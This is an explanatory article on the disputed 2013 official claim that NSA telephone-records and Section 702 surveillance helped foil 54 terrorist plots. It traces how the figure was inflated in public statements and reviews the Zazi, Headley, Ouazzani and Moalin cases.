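# Disputed claims of terrorist plots foiled by surveillance programs

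## The surveillance programs and what it means to foil a plot

In the summer of 2013, after leaked documents exposed two American surveillance programs, US officials defended both by saying the programs had helped stop 54 terrorist plots or events. Reviewers with access to the classified files examined the cases on the officials' list that involved one of the programs, the bulk collection of telephone records. They found none in which it had made a concrete difference to a threat against the United States. The officials' claim and the reviewers' finding can both be true, because a program can help an investigation that would have ended the same way without it.

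The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and analyzes foreign communications for the US government, ran both programs. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates terrorism inside the United States and received many of the leads. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, rules on national security surveillance in closed proceedings. In 2013 it normally heard only the government's lawyers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent, bipartisan agency in the executive branch whose five members weigh counterterrorism measures against privacy and civil liberties. Its chairman told a House committee that the board had received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, had access to secret court opinions, and had watched a demonstration of the telephone program at the NSA (Medine, 2014, *Statement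 of David Medine*).

### The telephone records program

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published the first article based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law Congress passed after September 11, 2001.

Telephone companies record the two numbers, date, time and duration of each call for billing. Data that describe a communication without its content are called metadata. According to PCLOB (2014), certain companies had to give the NSA virtually all of these records, the great majority of which were for calls with both ends inside the United States. The program did not allow the NSA to listen to calls. The records did not include subscribers' names, and the companies removed cell tower locations before sending them. However, a name was easy to find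 with a reverse directory or a subpoena.

From the end of 2001, the NSA gathered telephone metadata in bulk on the president's authority alone, until the surveillance court first accepted Section 215 as grounds for the program in May 2006. Section 215 had widened an older FBI power to ask the court for business records relevant to an investigation. The government then sought a new order about every ninety days, and the companies sent new records daily while each order was in force. The US government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), a white paper defending the program's legality, describes how the FBI obtained the orders and the NSA stored, searched and analyzed the records. The NSA could keep a record for five years, or longer if it turned up in a search.

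"Bulk" here refers to collecting large amounts of data without a specific search term or individual suspicion to limit it, as PCLOB later used the term. Under the telephone program, suspicion was required only after collection, when an analyst wanted to search the data.

### Contact chaining

Analysts could search the main database only by starting from a seed, usually a telephone number, that one of twenty-two designated NSA officials had approved. The official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. In an example from PCLOB, one intelligence report indicates that a person has emailed a known terrorism suspect to further terrorist activity, and another gives a telephone number that the same person probably uses. Together the two reports are enough to approve the number. An approval lasted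 a year, or six months if the number's user was probably an American.

To begin contact chaining, the analyst entered the seed, and the software returned every number that had been in contact with it, along with the date, time and duration of the calls. Those numbers were the first hop. The analyst could then open the complete calling records of each first-hop number, which produced the second hop, and those of each second-hop number, which produced the third. The software blocked any further hops.

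The numbers grow quickly. PCLOB's illustration supposes that each telephone has 75 contacts that have not already appeared in the chain:

- First hop: 75 numbers.
- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers.
- Third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

So one approved search could bring in records involving more than 420,000 telephone numbers. This figure depends heavily on how many new contacts each person is assumed to have. If each has 150, the third hop is eight times as large, at nearly 3.4 million.

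The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. AlterNet's *NSA Collected Data on Millions of Americans Just to Investigate 248 People* (2014) put the figure for 2013 at 423. Officials had reason to mention how few searches there were, but 300 seeds at 421,875 numbers each come to about 127 million, which is the basis for PCLOB's estimate of "over 120 million telephone numbers". The estimate assumes that no two seeds lead to the same people, but suspects in one network probably share many contacts. NSA technicians could also remove high-volume numbers, which would otherwise have linked many strangers to one another. The true total was probably lower, but the arithmetic doesn't show by how much.

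After the court approved a change in late 2012, the NSA's software began to run all approved seeds periodically, out to the third hop, without waiting for an analyst to type one in. It copied the results into a separate repository called the corporate store. Analysts could search that store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without needing suspicion about the particular number they typed in.

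PCLOB uses a hypothetical case to explain why an analyst would look beyond the first hop. Target A calls B, about whom the NSA knows nothing, and the pattern of their calls looks ordinary. An analyst who had to request records one person at a time would have no reason to ask for B's. If the results already include the second hop, the analyst can see that B also talks to C, a number of high interest. The analyst then knows that A and C are linked and that B may deserve attention. A search that found nothing could also be useful. If a suspect overseas had no telephone contact with anyone in the United States, knowing this helped investigators set aside a domestic connection and assign their people elsewhere.

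Either way, the program produced leads. The NSA passed telephone numbers to the FBI or another agency, whose agents had to work out who used them and whether it mattered. The program could therefore help stop an attack only through other people's work, most of which also drew on other sources. This makes credit hard to assign even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Section 702

The other program operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It collects the content of communications. The government may target foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the United States, and it needs no warrant for each one.

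The court's role differs accordingly. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report, describes a yearly cycle in which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications naming the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. These at present concern foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since a 2024 amendment, the international drug trade. They also submit written rules for choosing targets, searching the data and handling what analysts find about Americans. The judges review the rules and the agencies' record of following them. The agencies choose individual targets without the judges' approval, but each target must be likely to have information of a certified kind.

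Once the court has approved the package, the government can compel communications companies to help. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) describes two main routes. One is through companies that operate the internet's "backbone," the high-capacity lines that carry traffic between networks. The other is through email providers and similar firms, which must hand over the communications of a specific address.

Americans may not be targets, but when a target writes to someone in Chicago, the NSA also collects that exchange and keeps it in the same database. An analyst may later search the database for an American's name, number or address if the search is reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. This is called a U.S. person query. The FBI can search only the data related to its own open national security investigations, which covered about 3 percent of targets in 2025.

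Because the agencies pick each target individually, PCLOB has held since 2014 that Section 702 is not a bulk program, however large the volume. Analysts needed a suspicious number from another source before they could search the telephone records. Under Section 702, an analyst already reading a known extremist's email may find a message from a stranger asking how to make explosives, and that message can be the first sign of a plot. A figure such as 54, which combines the two programs, can't be used to judge either one alone. The distinction has also had practical consequences. The telephone program ended in 2015, while Section 702 remained law until June 2026, when it expired because Congress had failed to renew it. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that a court order kept the powers in effect for another year.

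### Contribution and but-for contribution

Saying that a program foiled a plot means that people planned an attack, that the attack failed or never took place, and that it would have been more likely to succeed without the program. The plan and its failure leave evidence, but someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the program.

The intelligence agencies used an easier test to compile their list, which included cases where one of the programs, in words that PCLOB quotes, "contributed to a success story". A *contribution* here is any use of a program's information in a case, whether or not it changed the outcome. For example, if the NSA sent the FBI a telephone number that agents already had in the file, that was a contribution. A *but-for contribution* is one without which the outcome would have been worse or would have come later. Telling the two apart requires the *counterfactual*,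 meaning what would have happened without the program, given the other methods available.

For the plainest outcome, whether the plot was stopped, this comes down to a subtraction:

**Value of the program in a case = chance of stopping the plot with the program − chance of stopping it with the next best method**

Claims of success most easily go wrong on the second term, when the program is compared with nothing at all. Without the telephone program, investigators could still get telephone records. The FBI could demand a suspect's records from the company with a subpoena or a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. PCLOB compared the two methods and found that bulk collection had advantages in speed, historical depth and breadth. A search of the NSA's database was almost instantaneous, while a request to a company might take days or longer. The database went back five years,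 while regulations required companies to keep records for only eighteen months, though some kept them much longer. The NSA could see three hops, while a request normally produced one.

The program could do better than a targeted request if the investigation depended on getting records days sooner, on a call too old for the phone company to have kept, or on a contact of a contact whom nobody would otherwise have checked. If none of these applied, the program added almost nothing to what a targeted request would have produced, however many of the NSA's phone numbers the FBI used.

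The two ways of counting can give very different totals, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a program supplies telephone numbers in twenty investigations of real plots.

| Invented cases | Number of cases | Chance of stopping the plot with the program | Chance with the next best method | Extra plots stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI already had the telephone numbers | 14 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
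| The telephone numbers arrived a few days sooner | 5 | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| Only the program pointed to the suspect | 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.4 |
| All cases | 20 | | | 0.5 |

Investigators can expect to stop 17.8 of the twenty plots with the program and 17.3 with the next best method. The program's expected effect is therefore half a plot, and four-fifths of that comes from a single case. Yet an official could truthfully tell a hearing that the program contributed to all twenty investigations and, if eighteen of the plots were stopped, that it had helped stop eighteen. Adding another fifty investigations like those in the first row would make the official's figure far more impressive without changing the program's expected effect.

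Real cases do not come with percentages, but a reviewer can establish from the files when the FBI first learned a suspect's name, whether another source had already given it the phone number in an NSA report, and whether agents used that number to do anything they were not about to do anyway. This requires access to classified records and some judgment about what competent investigators would have done next, so two honest reviewers may disagree about a close case.

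The subtraction is also a poor way to divide credit among sources that can substitute for one another. Suppose that an informant and a wiretap, alone or together, would give the FBI a 90 percent chance of stopping a plot, and that with neither the chance is 20 percent. Removing either one leaves the chance at 90 percent, so each scores zero, although losing both would lower it by 70 percentage points. The formula does suit the narrower decision of whether to keep one program while the others stay in place, which is the decision Congress and the president faced after June 2013.

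PCLOB accepted much of the objection, writing that intelligence work is cumulative and that it is rarely possible to identify one technique without which a plot would have succeeded. It still asked in each case whether investigators could have achieved similar results by narrower means, reasoning that a program affecting nearly every American needed a stronger justification than that it had been of some use.

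## How officials arrived at 54 and how the number spread

### From "dozens" to 54

On June 12, 2013, a week after *The Guardian*'s first article, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, testified before the Senate Appropriations Committee about cybersecurity, but senators kept asking about the leaks. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, asked how many terrorist acts the agency had stopped with the phone records it collected under the Patriot Act, according to The World's *Cybersecurity hearing* (2016). Alexander said that he had given an approximate number in a classified briefing. Democracy Now!'s *Alexander* (2013) quotes him as putting it at "dozens of terrorist events that these have helped prevent," without saying what "these" were. Leahy asked whether dozens had been critical, and Alexander answered "That is correct," in a clip from the news video *NSA chief*. Yet he told the senators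 that nobody could credit one program alone with preventing an attack, as The Daily Beast's *NSA* (2013) reported.

Leahy had asked only about the telephone program. Officials later credited it with contributing to twelve cases, so Alexander's "dozens" was accurate only if he was also counting cases involving Section 702.

Six days later he gave the House Intelligence Committee a firmer figure. The committee's transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Disclosure of National Security Agency* (2013), quotes him as saying that the two programs had supplied "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events" in more than twenty countries. He said that Section 702 had contributed to over 90 percent of them and that at least ten had involved threats based in the United States. He added that telephone records had also contributed "in the vast majority", but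 did not make clear whether he meant the vast majority of the ten or of the fifty. The numbers he gave later fit only the ten.

Alexander told the committee that he could offer only "50X" because other agencies were still checking every case and kept pointing out three or four that the NSA had missed. In October he told senators that the NSA and the FBI needed to keep better track of what resulted from the telephone program's leads. These remarks suggest that the agencies assembled the count in June 2013 by looking back through old cases for any contribution, rather than taking it from a running record of results.

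On June 21 the NSA gave several congressional committees a classified list of 54 cases. In a speech in Baltimore the following week, Alexander (2013), in *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander*, broke the total down in three ways:

- By region, 25 of the events were in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa, and 13 had a "homeland nexus," meaning some connection to the United States.
- By kind, 42 were disrupted plots and 12 were cases of material support, the crime of helping a terrorist group, for example by raising money for it.
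- By program, Section 702 data played a role in 53 of the 54. The telephone program contributed to 12 of the 13 cases with an American connection.

Fifty of the 54 led to arrests or detentions.

Only one of the 54 cases lacked Section 702 data, so at least eleven of the twelve telephone cases also used it. The thirteen cases with a "homeland nexus" did not all involve a planned attack on American soil. One was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who sent money to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia.

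### How the wording changed

Alexander's formal description of the number became more cautious as the number became exact. On June 18 he had spoken of "critical leads." In Baltimore he said the programs had "contributed to our understanding" in these cases and, in many of them, helped enable the disruption of plots. But in the same speech he said, "We have defended the nation 54 times, and our allies." Forty-one of the 54 events had no American connection.

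ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, collected the public statements about the figure that autumn. *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces both the careful and the careless versions of the claim to the NSA itself. A chart the agency declassified in July used careful wording, close to Alexander's in Baltimore. At a security conference in Las Vegas the same month, Alexander spoke of 54 "terrorist-related activities" and said that twelve were cases of material support, but a slide in his presentation read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED."

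Many politicians and journalists had made the change sooner. On the day Alexander first said "dozens," BuzzFeed News' *NSA Chief Grilled At Senate Hearing* (2013) carried the line "Says spying program has foiled 'dozens' of terrorist plots." At the June 18 hearing, the House committee's senior Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger, said in his opening remarks that the programs had helped prevent dozens of attacks, "many on U.S. soil," before Alexander had given any figure that day. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, then asked for two examples of how the programs "stopped those terrorist attacks." One example was Moalin, and when Thornberry asked what he had been plotting, Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, replied that Moalin had been giving financial support to a terrorist group.

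The Defense Department's news service made the same substitution in *NSA Chief* (Simeone, 2013), which described the hearing as testimony that the programs had prevented more than 50 terrorist plots. President Obama told an audience in Berlin that month that the information had averted at least 50 threats, adding, "So lives have been saved."

By July the number had become an argument against the Amash amendment, which aimed to bar the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records. The House narrowly defeated the amendment. Joe Heck, a Nevada Republican, said it would have eliminated Section 215, "which we know has thwarted 54 terrorist plots against the US (and counting)." He credited the telephone program with every case and treated them all as plots against the United States. In August, James Lankford of Oklahoma told constituents who asked about phone records that the program had interrupted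 "54 different terrorist plots here in the United States," and said this was documented. Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, credited both programs and mentioned Europe, but he said they had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. When he repeated the claim on CBS, the host gave the total as 56.

ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread*, a graphic accompanying the article, attributes statements of this stronger kind to at least six members of Congress from both parties, three television networks, *The New York Times* and the president. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, spoke of "thwarting and derailing 54 terrorist attacks."

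ProPublica asked the members' offices for the sources of their claims. A spokeswoman for Lynn Westmoreland, a Georgia Republican who had spoken of 54 foiled plots, said he was citing declassified information directly from the NSA. Langevin had said "attacks," but his office cited material the agency sent on August 1 that, by the office's account, described 54 "events" the programs had helped disrupt. The House Intelligence Committee also replaced "events" with "attacks" in a title on its websites, "54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection." An unclassified sheet with that title counts "13 plots in the U.S." and includes four examples from the NSA, one of which is Moalin's fundraising.

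Rogers's committee defended the stronger wording. Its spokeswoman told ProPublica that in each of the 54 cases the programs had either stopped an actual plot or put terrorists in jail before they could plot further. That is a reasonable argument for prosecuting people who finance terrorism, but counting the 54 cases as thwarted attacks assumes that each person jailed for material support would otherwise have helped carry out a separate attack.

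### The Senate hearings

Leahy also chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, and he returned to his June question at two of its hearings. By July 31 he had read the classified list. The committee's transcript, *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* (2014), records him saying that the list supported the value of Section 702 but did not show "dozens or even several terrorist plots" that the telephone program had helped prevent.

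Alexander was at a convention in Las Vegas that day, so his deputy, John Inglis, answered. Inglis said that there had been 54 cases over the life of both programs, that 13 had an American connection, and that telephone records had contributed to 12 of those. He said Leahy was asking more precisely whether the plots would have gone undisrupted but for the telephone program, a distinction the June statements had left out. He thought this was very hard to answer, because one tool might provide the first tip, others might show what the plot was, and police powers might stop it. One of the 13 cases, Moalin's, came "close to a 'but for' example." When Leahy asked whether it was safe to say that there were not 54 such cases, Inglis agreed that it was.

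Joyce, testifying alongside him, compared the government's tools to a baseball team, which needs players who hit singles as well as a most valuable player. He agreed with Leahy that the telephone program was less valuable than Section 702 in first uncovering a plot, but said it closed a gap that had existed before September 11. Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, presented the NSA's declassified chart and said the two programs "essentially work together."

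AP's *Leahy, NSA Clash Over Number Of Thwarted Plots* immediately reported from the hearing that the telephone program had contributed twelve times and that the 54 covered both programs. Lankford and Langevin made their statements in August, after this correction.

At a hearing on October 2, Leahy told Alexander that the 54 cases "were not all plots and they were not all thwarted" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, 2018). He then asked Alexander to agree that they were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. Alexander said yes. Leahy did not ask whether the cases had all been thwarted, so Alexander's answer did not concede that point.

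Leahy next asked whether Inglis had been right that the telephone program had made the difference in only one case. "He was right," Alexander said, adding that he believed Inglis had said two, though he might have that wrong. In the July transcript, Inglis named one. Alexander did not identify a second, and newspapers took their "one or perhaps two" from his uncertain recollection.

In his written testimony that day, *Opening Statement of GEN Keith B. Alexander, Director, NSA*, Alexander (2013) still used the larger number. He wrote that the agency's programs had "contributed to understanding and disrupting 54 terror related events," without separating plots from material support or one program from the other.

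The officials' own figures are enough to show how quickly the total shrinks when the question becomes more specific.

| Condition added at each step | Cases of any kind | Plots only |
|---|---|---|
| Either program contributed | 54 | 42 |
| The case had a connection to the United States | 13 | Not published; at most 12 |
| The telephone program contributed | 12 | Not published; at most 11 |
| The case would probably have ended differently without the telephone program | 1, perhaps 2 | None named; at most 1 |

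The figures in the right-hand column are partly inferred, because officials never published how many of the thirteen American cases were plots. The upper limits exclude Moalin's case, which was one of the thirteen and one of the twelve but concerned fundraising. Excluding it from the last row leaves at most one case, the unnamed second one that Alexander thought he remembered. So by October 2013, officials had not publicly identified any plot, in the sense of a plan to attack someone, that they said would have gone ahead without the telephone program.

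### Why the number grew

Much of the inflation began with the word "event," which was broad enough to cover both a bomb plot and a money transfer. It was so vague that most listeners replaced it with something more concrete. "Plot" was wrong for twelve of the 54 cases. "Attack" exaggerated more, because it suggests something close to happening, whereas Joyce had described a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, one of the officials' four public examples, as being in the "very initial stages."

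Combining the programs mattered more to Congress's decision, because Congress could end one and keep the other. By Alexander's October count, the telephone program had played no part in 42 of the 54 cases. (The number of disrupted plots also happens to be 42.) Citing all 54 against the Amash amendment therefore credited the telephone program with more than three times as many cases as the NSA claimed for it. Leahy complained in July that some of the program's supporters had repeatedly conflated the two programs, and said he did not think this was a coincidence.

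The phrase "helped prevent" can describe any contribution, but shortening it to "prevented" turns it into a claim of cause. Counting contributions also means the same case can be counted for more than one program. Section 702 was credited with 53 cases and the telephone program with 12, a total of 65 for only 54 events. Informants, foreign governments and police also worked on these cases, and each could compile a list of successes that overlapped with the others and was still accurate.

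Because the list was classified, outsiders could not use the evidence to correct any of this. The NSA had publicly identified only four cases. Leahy had read the full list of 54 and found the telephone program's share unconvincing, but he could not reveal the evidence behind his conclusion. Rogers's committee had received the same list and said it proved the programs saved lives, and voters had no way to tell which reading was better.

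### What officials could say in their defense

Officials gave Congress and the public most of the information needed to work out a smaller number. Within about a week of sending the list, Alexander, the NSA's director, published how many cases were plots, how many were material support, and that twelve involved the telephone program. Anyone who told constituents in August that phone records had stopped 54 plots in the United States contradicted figures that Alexander had read aloud in June. He and Inglis also answered plainly when Leahy asked them direct questions.

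Officials could fairly object to using 54 as the denominator for the telephone program, too. Inglis pointed out that the program was meant to find links between foreign terrorists and people inside the United States, so it was of little use in cases confined to Europe or Asia. It contributed to twelve of the thirteen cases where it was best placed to help, a much higher share than twelve of 54, though this still counts contributions rather than plots foiled. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, argued at the October hearing that plots foiled should not be the only measure, and proposed a "peace of mind" measure for searches that rule out a threat.

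Some critics also overstated their case. The Washington Times (2013) treated the 54 as the administration's original claim for the phone database and reported that Alexander had cut it to one or two. Alexander had given the figure for both programs together, and the one or two were cases that passed a stricter test. Leahy told the October hearing that Inglis had acknowledged there was no evidence that phone records had helped thwart "dozens or even several" plots, but those were Leahy's own words from July. Inglis had said that the program contributed to twelve cases and that one of them came close to depending on it.

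The defense is much weaker where the NSA itself made the stronger claim. Alexander had let "dozens" stand as the answer to a question about phone records, and he told his audience in Baltimore that the agency had defended the nation 54 times. A reporter obtained a letter to NSA employees, bearing his and Inglis's names, that credited the agency with having "contributed to keeping the U.S. and its allies safe from 54 terrorist plots." The NSA would not authenticate the letter, and it declined to comment when ProPublica asked it to clarify the programs' record.

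## The four cases officials named

In June 2013 officials declassified outlines of four of the 54 cases, which outsiders could then compare with court records. The first two, released in the week after the first leaks, involved Najibullah Zazi, who had planned to bomb the New York subway, and David Headley, who had been plotting against a Danish newspaper. Alexander and Joyce added two more at the House hearing on June 18. One involved Khalid Ouazzani, a Kansas City man in touch with people who had talked about bombing the New York Stock Exchange, and the other involved Basaaly Moalin. Kimberly Dozier's *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled*, an AP report on the hearing, called these "two other foiled plots," although Moalin had only sent money.

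PCLOB, which had access to classified files, later reconstructed all four cases in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board was reviewing the telephone program, so it wrote much less about whether investigators had needed Section 702.

### Najibullah Zazi and the New York subway

The NSA credited both programs in its unclassified summary. While monitoring al-Qaeda members overseas under Section 702, the agency found one of them in contact with an unknown person in the United States about explosives. It told the FBI, which identified Zazi in Colorado and sent back his telephone number. The NSA searched the telephone records for that number and found, among other leads, a previously unknown number for Adis Medunjanin, a co-conspirator. The summary then describes the FBI investigating "these leads" and tracking Zazi to New York, as if the telephone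 records had led agents to him.

The dates rule that out. According to PCLOB, the NSA intercepted Zazi's emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan on September 6 and 7, 2009. He was asking for the right mixture of ingredients for an explosive, in a tone that suggested he meant to use it soon. The FBI identified him with a national security letter and began watching his home near Denver around the clock on September 7. Events then moved quickly:

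- On September 8 Zazi searched online for home improvement stores in Queens, where he could buy acid for a bomb, and rented a car.
- On September 9 he set off for New York, and FBI agents followed him. More than 100 agents from the Denver office were working on the case.
- On September 10 police stopped him on the George Washington Bridge for what they told him was a random drug search, then let him go. At about this time investigators showed his photograph to a New York imam, who telephoned Zazi and told him what they had asked.
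- On September 12 he flew back to Colorado.
- On September 14 agents searched three apartments in Queens and found bomb components, along with evidence tying them to Zazi.
- On September 19 the FBI arrested him. He later pleaded guilty and cooperated.

Zazi said that he and his associates gave up the plan when they learned the government was watching them. So the investigation stopped the attack, but partly by accident, because investigators had tipped off their suspect.

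The telephone records contributed little to the investigation. The NSA gave the FBI a report on calls from Zazi's telephone early on and more leads later, but agents found his New York associates and the apartments by other means. PCLOB identified only one concrete result, Medunjanin's telephone number, and the FBI already knew he was connected to the plot.

The board found that none of bulk collection's advantages over a targeted request mattered here. Agents did not arrest Medunjanin until January 2010, so getting his number a few days sooner made no apparent difference. They also had Zazi's number and could have demanded his call records from the phone company.

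Joyce came close to conceding this at the Senate hearing in July 2013. After he said that the telephone program had "played a role" in the case, Leahy asked whether the role had been critical. Joyce replied that he was not calling it the most important tool, and he agreed that the FBI had already known about the man, though not that particular number. The exchange appears in emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago*, a post on a national security blog critical of the NSA. It may explain why Alexander later thought his deputy, Inglis, had named two cases that depended on the program, since Joyce had brought up Zazi just after Inglis named Moalin.

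There is a much stronger case that the intercepted emails were necessary to foil the plot. They were the first sign of it, and they arrived days before Zazi planned to assemble the bombs. Even so, Snowden argued that narrower surveillance could have caught him. Dozier noted that investigators could already monitor suspected terrorists' email accounts with a warrant before the law changed, and that the terrorist connection in this case was well established. This legal alternative would have helped only if someone had obtained a warrant for the courier's account before Zazi wrote to it, and nobody has shown that this would have happened.

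President Obama conceded the general point in a television interview that June. "We might have caught him some other way," he said, adding that the bomb might have failed or a police officer might have become suspicious. He argued that the programs increased the chances of preventing a catastrophe "at the margins". That reasonably describes the value of the emails, but Obama was defending both programs, and in this case almost all of the increase came from Section 702.

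### The Zazi case in the 2009 renewal debate

The Zazi investigation had already influenced surveillance law in 2009, while the telephone program was still secret. The Senate Judiciary Committee was considering a bill to renew Section 215. Leahy wanted to require that the records the government sought have some connection to a suspect, which would have been hard to reconcile with collecting nearly everyone's phone records. Feinstein persuaded him to accept a substitute without that requirement. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, then offered an amendment to restore it.

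Feinstein opposed the amendment by pointing to the Zazi case, according to the transcript cited by emptywheel. She told the committee that "the biggest investigation we've had since 9/11 is currently ongoing" and that she did not want to disturb it. She said Zazi's arrest showed that the FBI was learning to detect attacks before they happened. She later said that the higher standard would "end several classified and critical investigations" and that the FBI opposed it. The amendment failed, and Congress renewed Section 215 without the restriction.

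The post concludes that Feinstein misled her colleagues into thinking a narrower law would endanger the Zazi investigation. That fairly describes the impression she left, but her words allow other readings. She did not say that Section 215 had uncovered the plot, and she may have been thinking of several secret programs at once. The FBI could also use Section 215 to get ordinary business records, and the post speculates that agents might have used it to look for people buying hydrogen peroxide, which Zazi needed for his explosive.

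When Feinstein spoke, Medunjanin was still free and investigators could not be sure they had found everyone, so it was reasonable to be cautious about taking away a tool they were using. By June 2013, when officials chose this case as one of their first two public examples, Zazi had pleaded guilty and Medunjanin was serving a life sentence. Officials had had years to find out how little the telephone records had contributed.

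### David Headley, Copenhagen and Mumbai

Headley was a Chicago businessman with American and Pakistani citizenship. FBI agents arrested him at O'Hare airport in October 2009 as he was leaving for Europe. He had been helping to plan an attack on the Danish newspaper that published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. Prosecutors later also charged him with helping to organize the November 2008 attacks on Mumbai, which the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba carried out. He pleaded guilty and cooperated.

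Officials presented the Danish plot to reporters as an attack the programs had thwarted. The NSA claimed less in its written summary, which says analysts used Section 702 and telephone metadata alongside the FBI's own powers "to investigate" Headley's overseas associates and their part in his activities. The summary does not credit either program with finding Headley.

PCLOB found that law enforcement had identified him as a terrorism suspect and learned about his associates abroad without using Section 215. The NSA searched its telephone records and passed numbers to the FBI, but these only confirmed calls that agents had already traced using other powers.

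This leaves open how much Section 702 contributed, since the board was not reviewing that program. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a study by the Washington research organization New America, concluded that officials had exaggerated the NSA's role in the case. Intercepted communications could still have helped agents understand what Headley's contacts in Pakistan were planning. That would have contributed to an investigation already under way, which is roughly what the NSA claimed in its summary.

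The government had several chances to notice Headley much sooner. He had worked as an informant for the Drug Enforcement Administration. In 2005 one of his wives told investigators in New York that he had trained with Lashkar-e-Taiba, and in late 2007 another wife told officials at the American embassy in Islamabad that he was involved in terrorism. Neither warning led the government to stop him before the Mumbai attacks. New America cites his case as an example of agencies failing to understand or share information they already had, a problem that collecting more telephone records would not have solved.

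The Mumbai attack also makes this case harder to count as a success. The FBI arrested Headley nearly a year after that attack, which was the deadlier of his two projects, so only the Danish plot could still be prevented.

### Khalid Ouazzani and the New York Stock Exchange

The FBI called this investigation Operation Wi-Fi. According to the NSA, analysts using Section 702 to monitor an extremist overseas found in January 2009 that he was in contact with someone in Kansas City. PCLOB says the extremist was in Yemen. The FBI identified the contact as Ouazzani and discovered that he was communicating with other people in the United States, who were beginning to think about how to bomb the Stock Exchange.

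The NSA used the telephone program only after the FBI had discovered the plan and identified the people involved. It searched for their telephone numbers, it said, to make sure it had found everyone connected to the plot. PCLOB concluded that the numbers the NSA sent the FBI "simply mirrored" connections that agents had found independently, and it found nothing in the results that was unique to the program. The search could still have given investigators some reassurance that they had missed no one, but it could not have uncovered a plan the FBI already knew about.

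It is less clear whether there was a plot to foil. PCLOB, like Joyce, said the planning was in its "very initial stages." New America called the plot "notional" and said officials had exaggerated the threat. None of these descriptions includes a bomb, a date or a division of tasks.

In May 2010 Ouazzani pleaded guilty to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiring to provide material support to al-Qaeda. The support was money, and prosecutors did not charge him with planning to bomb the Exchange. His conviction does not settle the question, because a person can finance al-Qaeda without agreeing to attack a particular building. PCLOB wrote that all the individuals were eventually convicted "for their roles in the nascent plot," which is too strong in his case.

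There is a good argument for stopping people at this stage, because a vague idea can become a definite plan and waiting for a suspect to buy explosives is a serious risk. Section 702 may well deserve credit for leading the FBI to an al-Qaeda supporter in Kansas City whom it might not have found otherwise. But saying that the programs stopped an attack on Wall Street assumes the group would have developed a workable plan, avoided detection while preparing it and carried it out. The public evidence does not show that any of these was likely.

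### Basaaly Moalin and the San Diego telephone number

Moalin's case is the only one in which the telephone program supplied the first lead. In October 2007 the NSA was tracking a telephone number in Somalia because of its association with al-Shabaab. The NSA searched the telephone records, found an indirect connection to an unknown number in San Diego, and told the FBI.

Agents noticed that the San Diego number was linked to pending FBI investigations, and they opened a preliminary investigation. A national security letter and database checks led them to Moalin, a taxi driver who had come from Somalia in 1996. The FBI had investigated him before and closed the case for lack of information. In Dratel (2025), *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the Supreme Court to hear his case, Moalin's lawyer dates that investigation to 2003. Agents reopened the closed investigation and, with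 an order from the surveillance court, tapped his telephone from December 2007 until August 2008.

The calls led to charges against Moalin and three other Somali immigrants: an imam, another taxi driver and an employee of a hawala, an informal business that transfers money abroad. The indictment alleged that they sent $15,900 to support al-Shabaab. At trial, prosecutors set out to prove only $10,900, the figure in the Ninth Circuit's 2020 appeal ruling, *United States v. Moalin*. Some other accounts, including New America's, give $8,500. A jury convicted all four men on every count in February 2013, and Moalin received an 18-year sentence.

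Prosecutors did not accuse the men of planning an attack, and PCLOB considered it significant that the program's best example was a fundraising case. In the recorded calls, however, a man whom prosecutors identified as Aden Hashi Ayrow, a leading figure in al-Shabaab, asked Moalin for money and described planting a landmine and shelling the presidential palace in Somalia. Moalin offered him a house and said its attic was suitable for hiding documents and weapons. The defendants said the man on the calls was a local police commissioner and that their money supported regional administrations in a country without a working government. If the jury was right, the money supported violence in Somalia's civil war, but the case involved no plot against the United States.

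Joyce told Congress that without the NSA's tip the FBI "would not have been able to reopen that investigation." But PCLOB thought agents might well have noticed Moalin's number themselves, since it had already come up in several FBI investigations. The board also pointed out that the NSA had started from a specific number in Somalia, so the FBI could have asked American telephone companies for records of calls to or from that number without collecting anyone else's.

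The connection was indirect, so under that alternative agents would have needed at least one more round of requests to reach San Diego. The NSA's ability to follow several hops at once could therefore have mattered here, though it did not in Zazi's case. PCLOB acknowledged that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find the link. It knew of no sign that either the program's speed or its five years of records had been important, but it did not discuss the extra hops in this case.

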